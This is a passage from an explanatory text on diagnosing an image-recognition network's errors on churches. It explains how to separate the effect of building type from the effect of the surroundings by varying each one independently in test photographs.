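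A network that relied on lawns and leafy trees could show the same drop for a different reason. It would also fail on an Ethiopian church with a steeple if the church stood on a bare, dusty square. More photographs of unusual churches would help only if their surroundings also varied.

To tell whether a network's errors on churches come from the type of building or its surroundings, researchers would need photographs in which the two vary separately. If accuracy is low for churches without steeples in any surroundings, the network recognises too narrow a range of churches. If it is low for every type of church on bare ground, the surroundings are causing the errors. Both could be true, and differences in cameras, light or labelling could add to the gap in accuracy.
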